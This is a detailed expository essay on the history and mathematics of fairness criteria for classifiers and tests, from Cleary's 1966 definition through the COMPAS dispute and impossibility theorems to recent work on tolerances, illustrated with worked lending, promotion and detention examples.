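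T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. It applies when a college uses one regression line to predict all students' grades from their test scores. The test is biased against a group if its members consistently earn higher grades than the line predicts. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little sign of such bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

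Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can pass Cleary's check and still shut out most of a group's capable members. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be equal across groups. The lender violates this condition in group B's favour. It approves 450 applicants in group A, where 500 would repay (a ratio of 0.9), and 240 in group B, where 200 would repay (1.2).

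In the same year, Darlington expressed each of these ideas as a condition on the correlation between group membership, S, and test score, R. The last column of the table shows the correlation each condition requires if the true outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

| Condition | Idea behind it | Correlation between group and score |
|---|---|---|
| r(S,R) = r(S,Y) / r(R,Y) | Cleary's | 0.4 |
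| r(S,R) = r(S,Y) | Thorndike's | 0.2 |
| r(S,R) = r(S,Y) × r(R,Y) | Group has no effect on the score beyond the outcome | 0.1 |
| r(S,R) = 0 | Statistical parity | 0 |

If the variables are jointly normal, the third condition corresponds to equalized odds and the fourth to statistical parity. The first three conditions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in their outcomes. For a weaker test, Cleary's condition allows the largest of the three differences between the groups' scores, the third condition allows the smallest, and Thorndike's falls midway between them. Darlington remarked that such a compromise may satisfy nobody.

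Equality of opportunity, under almost the same name, comes from Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection*, published by the American College Testing Program as a report in 1972 and as a journal article the next year. Under her "equal opportunity model", a selection procedure is fair if applicants who could succeed have the same probability of selection in every group. To show how much the choice of definition matters, Cole imagined 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. One regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense, but the minority's average score is lower. About 31% of the minority applicants could succeed, compared with 50% of the majority.

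| Selection rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal opportunity (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| A fixed bonus for minority applicants (Darlington's own proposal) | 20% | 20% |

Under the first rule, roughly 10% of the minority applicants who could have succeeded get a place, compared with 37% of their majority counterparts. Under Cole's rule, the figure is 32% for both.

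In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in the form of equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. They did not recommend it, because they believed it required the groups to have equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this belief was mistaken, and the lender satisfies equalized odds even though its two groups have different base rates.

### Why the research stopped

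The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to test fairness. Research on quantitative definitions of fairness then nearly stopped. The many existing definitions conflicted, and nobody had found a statistical reason to prefer one. Several of the researchers had concluded that no such reason existed, because each formula contained a value judgement. Petersen and Novick argued that group parity could endorse the discrimination it was meant to correct, and wanted institutions to state openly how much they valued reducing disadvantage. In 2001, Cole called the results of this research disappointing. Hutchinson and Mitchell think interest died out as researchers pursued an unambiguous test of fairness and lost touch with what society, politics and the law needed.

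Some researchers turned to individual test questions. Under a method called differential item functioning, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This criterion has the same form as equalized odds, with an answer in place of a decision. It was easier to apply because researchers could use the test as a whole to measure ability, instead of college grades or job reviews that might themselves be biased.

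From 1981, the US Employment Service reported some applicants' test results as percentiles within their own ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies noted that this erased the average differences between groups in reported scores, which amounts to imposing statistical parity on the scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice and also prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. Cole's rule sets a separate cut-off for each group, so it would fall under the same prohibition if an American employer used it for hiring.

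### The argument for equal true positive rates

Cole and Hardt's group argue for the criterion in similar ways, from three premises: the label Y records who deserves the favourable decision, only deserving people have a claim to it, and this claim is a right not to have worse odds than equally deserving people in another group. The claim is not a right to the loan or college place itself, since there may be too few places and nobody can identify every deserving person in advance.

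The third premise is that the decision-maker, who can improve the model, should bear the consequences of poor prediction, instead of applicants, who can't. Without this premise, a decision-maker could still argue that its model is less able to recognise good applicants in group B and that it has no wish to treat them worse. Cole wrote that the equal opportunity model "places the burden of improving prediction on the selecting institution", more than forty years before Hardt and colleagues made the same case.

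### When the labels are biased

The premise about labels is the weakest in many applications. Thorndike warned in 1971 that discussions of fairness had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of success. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* raises this objection to every method that judges a test against an outside measure, including Cole's. If the outside measure is biased, a fair test can look unfair or, probably more worrying, an unfair test can look fair.

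A company trains a model to choose people for promotion, using managers' reviews as labels. It employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each do their jobs well. The managers gave good reviews to all 500 of the men who do their jobs well but to only 300 of the 500 women who do, because they marked down the 200 who worked part-time. The model learns this pattern and promotes 80% of the people with good reviews and 10% of those with poor reviews.

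| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Do their jobs well | 500 | 500 |
| Received a good review | 500 | 300 |
| Promoted, with a good review | 400 | 240 |
| Promoted, with a poor review | 50 | 70 |
| True positive rate, according to the reviews | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, according to the reviews | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate, according to actual performance | 80% | 52% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly according to the company's records. In reality, a woman who does her job well has a 52% chance of promotion (240 of the 300 with good reviews and 20 of the 200 with poor ones), while an equally good man has an 80% chance. A perfect model, which would promote all 1,000 good workers and no one else, would look worse in the audit. Its false positive rate would appear to be 0% for men and 29% for women, because promoting the 200 part-time women would count as 200 mistakes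 under the company's records.

The difference in selection rates, 45% for men and 31% for women, is evidence of the problem only because men and women in the example perform equally well, and the company cannot learn that from its reviews.

Arrest records have the same defect. An offender whom the police never caught has the same label as someone who committed no crime, so the two are wrongly grouped together when error rates are based on arrests. Hardt and colleagues accept that the measurement of the target may be unreliable or biased, and ask people who know the field to scrutinize it. They also say that their criterion does not prove whether a model is fair.

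A label can be accurate and still too coarse. Cole conceded that the equal opportunity model treats success as all or nothing, although colleges and employers often care about degrees of it. Ignoring degrees can affect the test's result because some people are easier to recognise as deserving than others. Suppose 400 of the 500 repayers in group A can repay comfortably and 100 can only just repay, while the 200 repayers in group B are split evenly between the two. A model that ignores group and approves 90% of the comfortable repayers and 60% of the marginal ones has a true positive rate of 84% in group A and 75% in group B. It fails equality of opportunity even though it treats people in the same financial position alike.

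Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that a test that measures ability the same way in two groups generally cannot have equal true positive and true negative rates in both. If the groups differ in average ability but not in spread, the true positive rate will be higher in the group with the higher average, and the true negative rate higher in the other.

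### Outcomes that nobody observes

People who were turned down, such as the lender's refused applicants, often have no label. Robert Guion, who studied hiring, noted in 1966 that an employer can observe success and failure only after selection.

This gap is serious for the true positive rate, because the denominator includes refused applicants who would have repaid. In group B, the lender observes 160 loans repaid and 80 in default. If 40 of the 760 refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 160/200, or 80%, as before. If 240 of them would have, it is 160/400, or 40%. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, so it can't calculate the true positive rate from them. It can calculate precision, which depends only on the people it approved.

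A lender can approve a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, chosen at random, to learn whether they repay, but some of these loans will go bad. It can also look at how refused applicants handled their other debts. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues used include defaults on any account known to the credit bureau, so they cover people whom a particular lender would have refused. The data are least informative about people who could not get credit from anyone.

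Evaluating a new model only on past borrowers does not solve the problem. If loan officers approved people from group B only when their finances were outstanding, the repayers from group B in the records will be unusually easy to recognise. A model could have equal true positive rates for both groups in those records, then reject many people from group B with ordinary finances who would repay, once lenders use it on all applicants.

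### When a positive decision is a burden

Equality of opportunity places no condition on how a classifier treats people whose true outcome is negative. This may be acceptable in hiring, where those people could not do the job, but it is a bad omission when they are the people a mistake would harm.

Suppose a court uses a model to decide whom to detain before trial, and "positive" means that someone would reoffend if released. In each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 300 would reoffend, and the court detains 210 of them, or 70%. Of the 700 in each group who would not reoffend, it detains 70 in group A and 210 in group B. The true positive rates are equal, so the model satisfies equality of opportunity, but a defendant who would not reoffend has a 10% chance of detention in group A and a 30% chance in group B.

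The mistake is in the coding, because Hardt and colleagues define the positive outcome as the advantaged one. If the court counts not reoffending as the positive outcome and release as the positive decision, the true positive rates become 90% and 70%, and the model correctly fails the test.

Recoding does not help if both kinds of error harm people. An invasive medical examination benefits patients who have the suspected disease and hurts those who do not, so false negatives and false positives can both harm patients. Equalized odds fits such a case better than equality of opportunity. It may also fit lending better, if one thinks that a loan someone cannot repay harms them more than a refusal.

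### Who pays for poor prediction

To illustrate the incentive argument, suppose that the lender's model works well in group A but was trained on few people like those in group B. The most profitable thresholds approve 80% of repayers in group A and 50% in group B. Without a fairness requirement, the harm falls on the 100 repayers the lender refuses in group B. If the group is small, the lender may not find it worthwhile to do anything about them.

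Equality of opportunity, by contrast, requires the lender to lower its threshold in group B to reach 80% there. If this brings in 60 more people who repay and 120 more who default, and a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, the lender loses the equivalent of the profit from 660 good loans. It would therefore gain from any better model that cost less than that to build. Cole noticed the same effect in college admissions. When a test predicts poorly for one group, the college admits more of that group under the equal opportunity model, but fewer if it selects applicants by highest predicted performance.

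Equalized odds strengthens the incentive, because the lender must give up its superior accuracy in group A and classify everyone as inaccurately as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict. The cost then depends on the size of both groups, so neglecting even a tiny group can be expensive.

But a lender could instead reduce the true positive rate in group A to 50% by refusing 150 more people who would repay. That costs it at most the profit from 150 good loans, which is much cheaper than 660, and it helps nobody in group B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The lender would still profit from a better model, so it still has an incentive to build one, but until it does, the main effect is to make some people in group A worse off. The lender could also advertise less in group B's neighbourhoods, since people who never apply do not count in either rate.

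Another difficulty is that the decision-maker does not bear the whole cost. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans, but they still consider the incentives correct. This seems reasonable where more data would improve the predictions. But some outcomes depend on illnesses and layoffs that no lender could foresee, and in those cases the requirement is a permanent cost to the lender.

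### Equality of opportunity in Rawls and Roemer

The term "equality of opportunity" has a long history in political philosophy. A narrow version, "careers open to talents", requires only that employers judge applicants by relevant qualifications. John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should also have the same prospects, regardless of the social position they were born into.

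Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, connect this to classifiers with a formula from economics. Let c be a person's circumstances, for which nobody should hold the person responsible, and let e be "effort", a label for everything that can justify unequal results, including talent. Rawls's principle requires the distribution of benefits, F, to be the same for everyone with the same e:

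F(· \| c, e) = F(· \| c′, e)

They then treat the sensitive attribute as the circumstance and measure a person's benefit as what they get minus what they deserve. If the true outcome Y represents what someone deserves, a person who would repay has a benefit of 0 with a loan and −1 without one, while a person who would default has a benefit of +1 with a loan and 0 without one. Giving both groups the same distribution of benefits at each level of desert means equalizing their true positive rates and their false positive rates. Rawls's principle therefore corresponds to equalized odds, whereas equality of opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires only equal true positive rates.

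The result depends on using the label Y to measure what people deserve. If everyone is assumed to be equally deserving, the same formula yields statistical parity. Heidari and colleagues conclude that equalized odds is a valid measure only after checking whether people with the same label are equally deserving, because labels may reflect the effects of past injustice.

The statistical criterion also leaves out most of what Rawls wanted. His principle assumes that circumstances have not already shaped e, but the criterion takes the lender's unequal base rates as given, regardless of the schools, wages or inheritances behind them. It covers one decision about the people who applied, whereas Rawls was concerned with people's chances of reaching that point.

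The economist John Roemer dealt with unequal starting points by comparing people with others in the same circumstances. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If education is treated as effort, Rawls's formula gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among the applicants of their own sex.

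Roemer's approach can lead back to statistical parity when applied to the lender. If people at the same percentile of their own group must have the same chance of a loan, the two groups' selection rates have to be equal. Whether that is the right comparison depends on how much of an applicant's ability to repay we attribute to circumstances. Roemer proposed that each society settle such questions democratically.

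## When the criteria can and cannot hold together

The lender's model satisfies equalized odds but fails statistical parity, and it has no way to satisfy both without becoming useless. In each group,

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Under equalized odds, the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's then leaves

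gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the lender this is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21, the same 21 percentage points as before. Statistical parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. If those two rates are equal, an applicant who would repay has no better chance of a loan than one who would default.

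### How the conflict grows with the base-rate gap

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same result and examine what happens as base rates move apart. With the lender's error rates, a 5-point difference in base rates produces a 3.5-point gap in selection rates, and a 30-point difference produces the 21-point gap. The gap grows as predictions improve, and for a perfect predictor it equals the difference in base rates.

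They also show the conflict on a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Suppose that both groups must have a selection rate of 45%. For each group, the pairs of rates that meet this requirement form a straight line. Group A's line falls one point for every point it moves to the right, while group B's falls four, because group B has four defaulters for every repayer. The lines cross only where both rates are 45%, which is equivalent to a lottery. Under any useful classifier, the two groups are therefore at different points on the plot.

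When a Dutch agency uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights wants it to compare each group's share of the people chosen with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, prove that this comparison is the same as statistical parity. A profile can fail the test even if its error rates are equal in both groups, and can pass even if they are very unequal. They recommend checking whether base rates differ between the groups before relying on the result. This is sensible but often difficult, since agencies tend to use statistical parity because they don't know the true outcomes.

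### Statistical parity with equality of opportunity

Statistical parity and equality of opportunity can both hold when base rates differ, even for a classifier that predicts reasonably well. Equality of opportunity does not constrain the false positive rate, so the lender can adjust that rate in each group to make the selection rates match.

To do so, it leaves its decisions in group A unchanged and approves 450 people in group B instead of 240. It still approves 160 of group B's 200 repayers, so the true positive rate stays at 80%. The other 290 loans go to people who will default, which raises the false positive rate in group B from 10% to 36.25% (290/800) and cuts precision from 67% to 36% (160/450).

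The damage to precision is unavoidable, because in each group

precision = base rate × true positive rate / selection rate

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same selection rate, their precisions are in the same ratio as their base rates. Group B's base rate is two-fifths of group A's, so its precision must be two-fifths of group A's too.

Bargh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank selects mortgage applications for full review. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. The bank selects 30% of each group and 70% of the people in each group who would repay on time. It selects 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay on time, but 26% of the young workers who would not.

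The lender could instead match the groups by approving only 240 people in group A. But 240 loans can reach at most 48% of the 500 repayers there, so the true positive rate in both groups would have to fall from 80% to 48% or lower.

A model that satisfies both criteria may therefore still predict better for one group than for the other. If base rates differ and the model predicts better than chance, its false positive rates must also be unequal.

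### The COMPAS dispute

Most of the modern research on these conflicts followed an argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether each was booked into jail for a new offence within two years.

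In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Research on COMPAS treats reoffending as the positive outcome, the reverse of the convention used for the lender, so a false positive here is someone labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
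| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

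ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be labelled low risk. If a low-risk label is the favourable decision and not reoffending is the positive outcome, COMPAS fails equality of opportunity because its true positive rate is 55% for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants.

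Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, since a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Researchers led by Anthony Flores found that the scores were also well calibrated. Neither Northpointe nor the researchers disputed the critics' finding that the error rates differed.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same 6,150 defendants and confirmed both sets of findings. The scores were approximately calibrated, and they approximately satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for "higher risk" was 4 or above. The error rates were unequal at every cut-off. The imbalance was still large when only scores above 7 counted as higher risk, as some critics had argued they should because they considered ProPublica's cut-off too low.

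*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and precisions in the table above are therefore too high. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding.

### Chouldechova's equation

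Chouldechova showed that some difference in error rates had to follow from predictive parity. Take a group with base rate p. The share of the group who are true positives is p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, and the share who are false positives is (1 − p) × FPR. With a precision of v, there are (1 − v)/v false positives for each true positive. Hence (1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − v)/v, which rearranges to

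FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

This gives the correct value for both of the lender's groups: 1 × (50/400) × 0.8 = 0.1 for group A and ¼ × (80/160) × 0.8 = 0.1 for group B. The equation holds for every classifier because it only restates the counts in the confusion table.

Now suppose the lender wants the same precision in both groups, 89%, while still approving 80% of repayers. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 2.5% in group B (¼ × ⅛ × 0.8), compared with 10% in group A. When two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

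A lender that never approves a defaulter is an exception, though this is rarely possible. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and its true positive rates can be equal even if it rejects many people who would have repaid.

For COMPAS, the equation shows that some imbalance was inevitable, but not that all of it was. Suppose white defendants had had the same precision and false negative rate as Black defendants. Their false positive rate would then have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The gap would have been 17 points in false positive rates and zero in false negative rates, whereas COMPAS had gaps of 21 and 20 points. Reaching those rates would have required better predictions for white defendants than COMPAS made, so this doesn't prove that Northpointe could easily have reached them.

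The imbalance can also cause harm itself. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which judges automatically give a longer sentence to anyone labelled high risk. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the groups by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds 12 months, the Black defendants among them would serve on average 2.6 months more than the white defendants.

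### Calibration and average scores

COMPAS produces scores, and a court may use the scores themselves without fixing a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the conflict for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups.
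- People whose true outcome is negative have the same average score in both groups.

The conditions on averages are weaker than equalized odds for a score, which requires the whole distributions to match. Even so, the three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

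p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which is the same as (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). In group A, where p is 50%, this means that x = 1 − y. In group B, where p is 20%, it means that 4x = 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, then x = 4x, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1.

When base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and do not restrict x and y in this way. One way to meet all three conditions is then to give everyone the base rate as their score, but that score does not help anyone make a decision. Equal base rates allow a score to be both fair and informative but do not guarantee that such a score exists.

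The theorem still applies to a lender that never approves a defaulter, because calibration also covers the people it refuses. If the lender approves 60% of repayers in each group and no defaulters, calibration fails because 29% of the people refused in group A would have repaid (200 of 700), compared with 9% in group B (80 of 880).

The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a parole board that estimated risks by discussion would face the same conflict as a computer program. Kleinberg and colleagues also apply it to a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women than men. Any imperfect test must be miscalibrated for one sex, or give different average scores to male and female carriers, or to male and female non-carriers.

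Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with positive outcomes have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

With an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. Since the lender's base rates differ by 0.30, its repayers would need an average score of almost 0.9. With an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, which is larger than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts the lender. The function gives a fairly loose bound, though, and a later bound is tighter.

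### Any two of three

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give short proofs that cover the main criteria in pairs. They group the criteria for scores into independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence is statistical parity and separation is equalized odds, each applied to the whole distribution of scores. Sufficiency means that among people with a score of s, the same share f(s) have a positive outcome in both groups. Calibration is the case in which f(s) = s.

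If base rates differ, any two of these conflict.

**Independence and separation.** The equation at the start of the section applies at every threshold, so equal selection rates and equal error rates force the share of repayers above each threshold to equal the share of defaulters above it. Repayers and defaulters therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the score carries no information about repayment.

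**Independence and sufficiency.** Under sufficiency, the average of f(S) in each group is that group's base rate. Under independence, both groups have the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average of f(S). If the base rates differ, no score can satisfy both criteria, not even an uninformative one.

**Separation and sufficiency.** Let y and x now be the averages of f(S) among people with positive and negative outcomes. Separation makes them the same in both groups. Each group's base rate is p × y + (1 − p) × x, and subtracting one group from the other gives

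gap in base rates = gap in base rates × (y − x)

So y − x = 1. Because both averages lie between 0 and 1, y is 1 and x is 0, and f(S) predicts the outcome perfectly.

Darlington showed in 1971 that similar conditions on correlations conflict, and Barocas and colleagues had already proved versions of all three results. Smola and Smola go further for separation and sufficiency, proving that a perfect score is the only exception.

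Criteria for yes-or-no decisions can hold together in more cases than the corresponding criteria for scores. The table shows decisions that satisfy different pairs of these criteria when the lender's base rates are 50% and 20%. Each cell gives the value for group A, then group B.

| Criteria that hold | Loans | Loans repaid | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
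|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds (the lender's model) | 450, 240 | 400, 160 | 45%, 24% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 67% |
| Statistical parity and equality of opportunity | 450, 450 | 400, 160 | 45%, 45% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 36% | 89%, 36% |
| Equality of opportunity and predictive parity | 450, 180 | 400, 160 | 45%, 18% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 2.5% | 89%, 89% |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | 200, 200 | 160, 160 | 20%, 20% | 32%, 80% | 8%, 5% | 80%, 80% |

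The last row is consistent with the proof that independence and sufficiency conflict. Its decisions satisfy predictive parity, but predictive parity compares only the people who got loans. Among those refused, 43% would have repaid in group A and 5% in group B, so the decisions fail sufficiency.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

If an auditor responds to these conflicts by dropping one criterion and checking many others, those checks cannot establish that two groups are alike in every respect a criterion might measure. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can do this.

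Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. For statistical parity, the quantity is 1 for each approved applicant and 0 for each refused one. For any list of m such criteria, two groups can differ and still pass them all, provided there are at least m + 2 separate kinds of applicant. Suppose the groups start out identical, and the shares of m + 2 kinds then change in one group. These changes are m + 2 unknowns, but passing the m criteria and keeping the total at 100% imposes only m + 1 equations, so some change always satisfies them all.

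Suppose, for example, that an auditor checks the average score and the share of each group that scores above 0.5.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 35% |

Groups A and B both have an average score of 0.5, and half of each group scores above 0.5. A lender that sets its threshold at 0.7 will still select 25% of group A and 35% of group B. The auditor could also check that threshold, but could then miss some other difference. Such differences can occur even if base rates are equal.

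The theorem shows that a checklist cannot certify that the groups' data have exactly the same distribution. This does not mean a checklist can never certify fairness, because a difference in distribution is not necessarily unfair. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether such a difference matters depends on the application. An auditor needs only one number from each group to check statistical parity for one fixed yes-or-no classifier. If the data can take only a limited number of values, as in the table, a finite list is enough to show that the groups have the same distribution.

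A short list of well-chosen criteria may also detect most of the difference between groups. Smola and Smola measured the squared distance between groups in three data sets and calculated how much would remain once the groups satisfied the most informative general-purpose criteria. Only 10% would remain after 2 criteria for the COMPAS data, 12 criteria for a US census data set comparing men and women, and 30 criteria for California census data comparing white and non-white people. These criteria are mathematical combinations of features rather than rates a regulator would recognise.

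### The frontier between fairness and information

Smola and Smola also work out how much information a classifier can keep if it only approximately satisfies independence and separation. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure information by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, ignoring the sign. A lottery scores 0 and a perfect classifier 1. In each group, this number cannot exceed

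(gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

where the error rates are the true and false positive rates. The lender's model scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Its gap in selection rates is 0.21 and its error rates are equal, so the limit is 0.21/0.30, also 0.7. The lender has as much information as its unfairness, measured this way, allows.

Satisfying statistical parity and equality of opportunity instead eliminates the gap in selection rates but creates a gap of 26.25 points in false positive rates. The total unfairness rises from 21 to 26.25 points, while the information in group B falls from 0.7 to about 0.44. But adding the gaps together weights them equally, which someone who cares mainly about selection rates has no reason to accept.

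A lender can move along the frontier by ignoring its model for some applicants. If it refuses a random half of applicants and uses the model for the rest, its true positive rate falls to 40% and its false positive rate to 5% in both groups. The gap in selection rates and the information both halve, the gap to 10.5 points. This is levelling down again, because nobody gains a loan and half of the people who would have received one are now refused.

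The straight-line frontier extends only as far as the most informative classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Beyond that point, a developer can gain information only by letting error rates differ, and the amount gained for a given difference depends on the data. In their experiments, Smola and Smola traced the frontier with linear programming and trained several systems designed to remove group information from the features while keeping what is useful for prediction. Most of these systems fell well short of the frontier, and none could have fully achieved both goals. When base rates differ, features that satisfy independence and separation exactly carry no information about the outcome, for the same reason that a score satisfying both carries none.

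Their bound for calibrated scores is tighter than the earlier one. If the groups' average scores differ by at most d, both among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative ones, then the average distance between a person's score and their true outcome (0 or 1) is at most

d / gap in base rates

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 30 points apart, the average distance can be at most 0.17. A calibrated score that gives everyone either 0.1 or 0.9 has an average distance of 0.18, so the lender would need a slightly more accurate score. If the base rates were only 10 points apart, the limit would be 0.5, which every calibrated score meets.

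### Room within small tolerances

A more optimistic reply to the impossibility theorems relies on this sensitivity to the size of the base-rate gap. Most organisations would accept a classifier whose error rates differed by a few points between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) studies what is possible under that weaker standard.

They divided the possible values of the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision into steps of one percentage point. For many pairs of base rates, they then counted the combinations in which all three measures matched across two groups to within a tolerance. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, they found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they report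 that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

The most combinations were possible when both base rates were near 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% allowed more combinations than 10% and 20%, and high precision also increased the number. Groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, usually allow fewer combinations, because their base rates differ at least as much as those of the broader groups, and often more.

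The lender can also find a solution with a 5-point tolerance, even though its base rates differ by 30 points. Suppose it approves 400 repayers and 40 defaulters in group A, and 170 repayers and 24 defaulters in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 3% |
| Precision | 91% | 88% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 19% |

Equalized odds and predictive parity both hold to within 5 points. To achieve this, the lender needs a model that predicts much better in group B than its current one, approving more repayers and less than a third as many defaulters. The statistical parity gap grows to about 25 points. A defaulter in group A is still more than two and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in group B, which is easy to miss when the tolerance is stated in percentage points.

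Bell and colleagues also checked, in five real data sets, whether they could select a given share of the people so that both error rates and precision approximately matched across groups, while keeping precision at or above a target of 70%.

| Task | Groups | Base rates | Shares selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Women, men | 44%, 49% | All |
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | All |
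| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, New York | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Women, men | 4%, 11% | None |

These results show only that an acceptable set of people existed in the data. The program that searched for solutions could use everyone's true outcome to select people. A real classifier has to find such a set from the features alone, and it may be unable to.

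Selecting very few people also makes the error rates easy to match, since they are all small. In the diabetes data, 62% of the patients were at risk. Selecting 10% of them with 70% precision would flag about 11% of the people at risk and about 8% of the others. A difference of a few points is large relative to either rate. I trust the optimistic reply most when base rates are moderately close, the model is accurate and the rates being compared are well above the tolerance. The COMPAS data have a base-rate gap of only 12 points, but the model is too inaccurate to benefit much.

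*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses findings like these to argue that developers should keep several inconsistent measures instead of choosing one. This is reasonable for monitoring a system, where a change in any measure may reveal a problem, but it doesn't help a lender decide what to do when improving one measure makes another worse.

Other work relaxes the assumptions of the theorems. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that calibrated scores can sometimes produce decisions with equal error rates. This contradicts neither theorem, because calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the decisions. The precision of the decisions will still differ between groups if base rates do.

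The 2026 paper lets people's behaviour depend on the decision rule. If applicants know what a lender rewards, some may change their finances in response, so the rule partly determines the base rates. The paper constructs rules under which equal error rates and predictive parity both hold, even when the groups face quite different costs. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the resulting behaviour, so such a rule must equalise the base rates if it makes both kinds of error. This is more attractive than tolerating a gap, but it depends on people being able to respond, and someone without savings or a steady job may not be able to.

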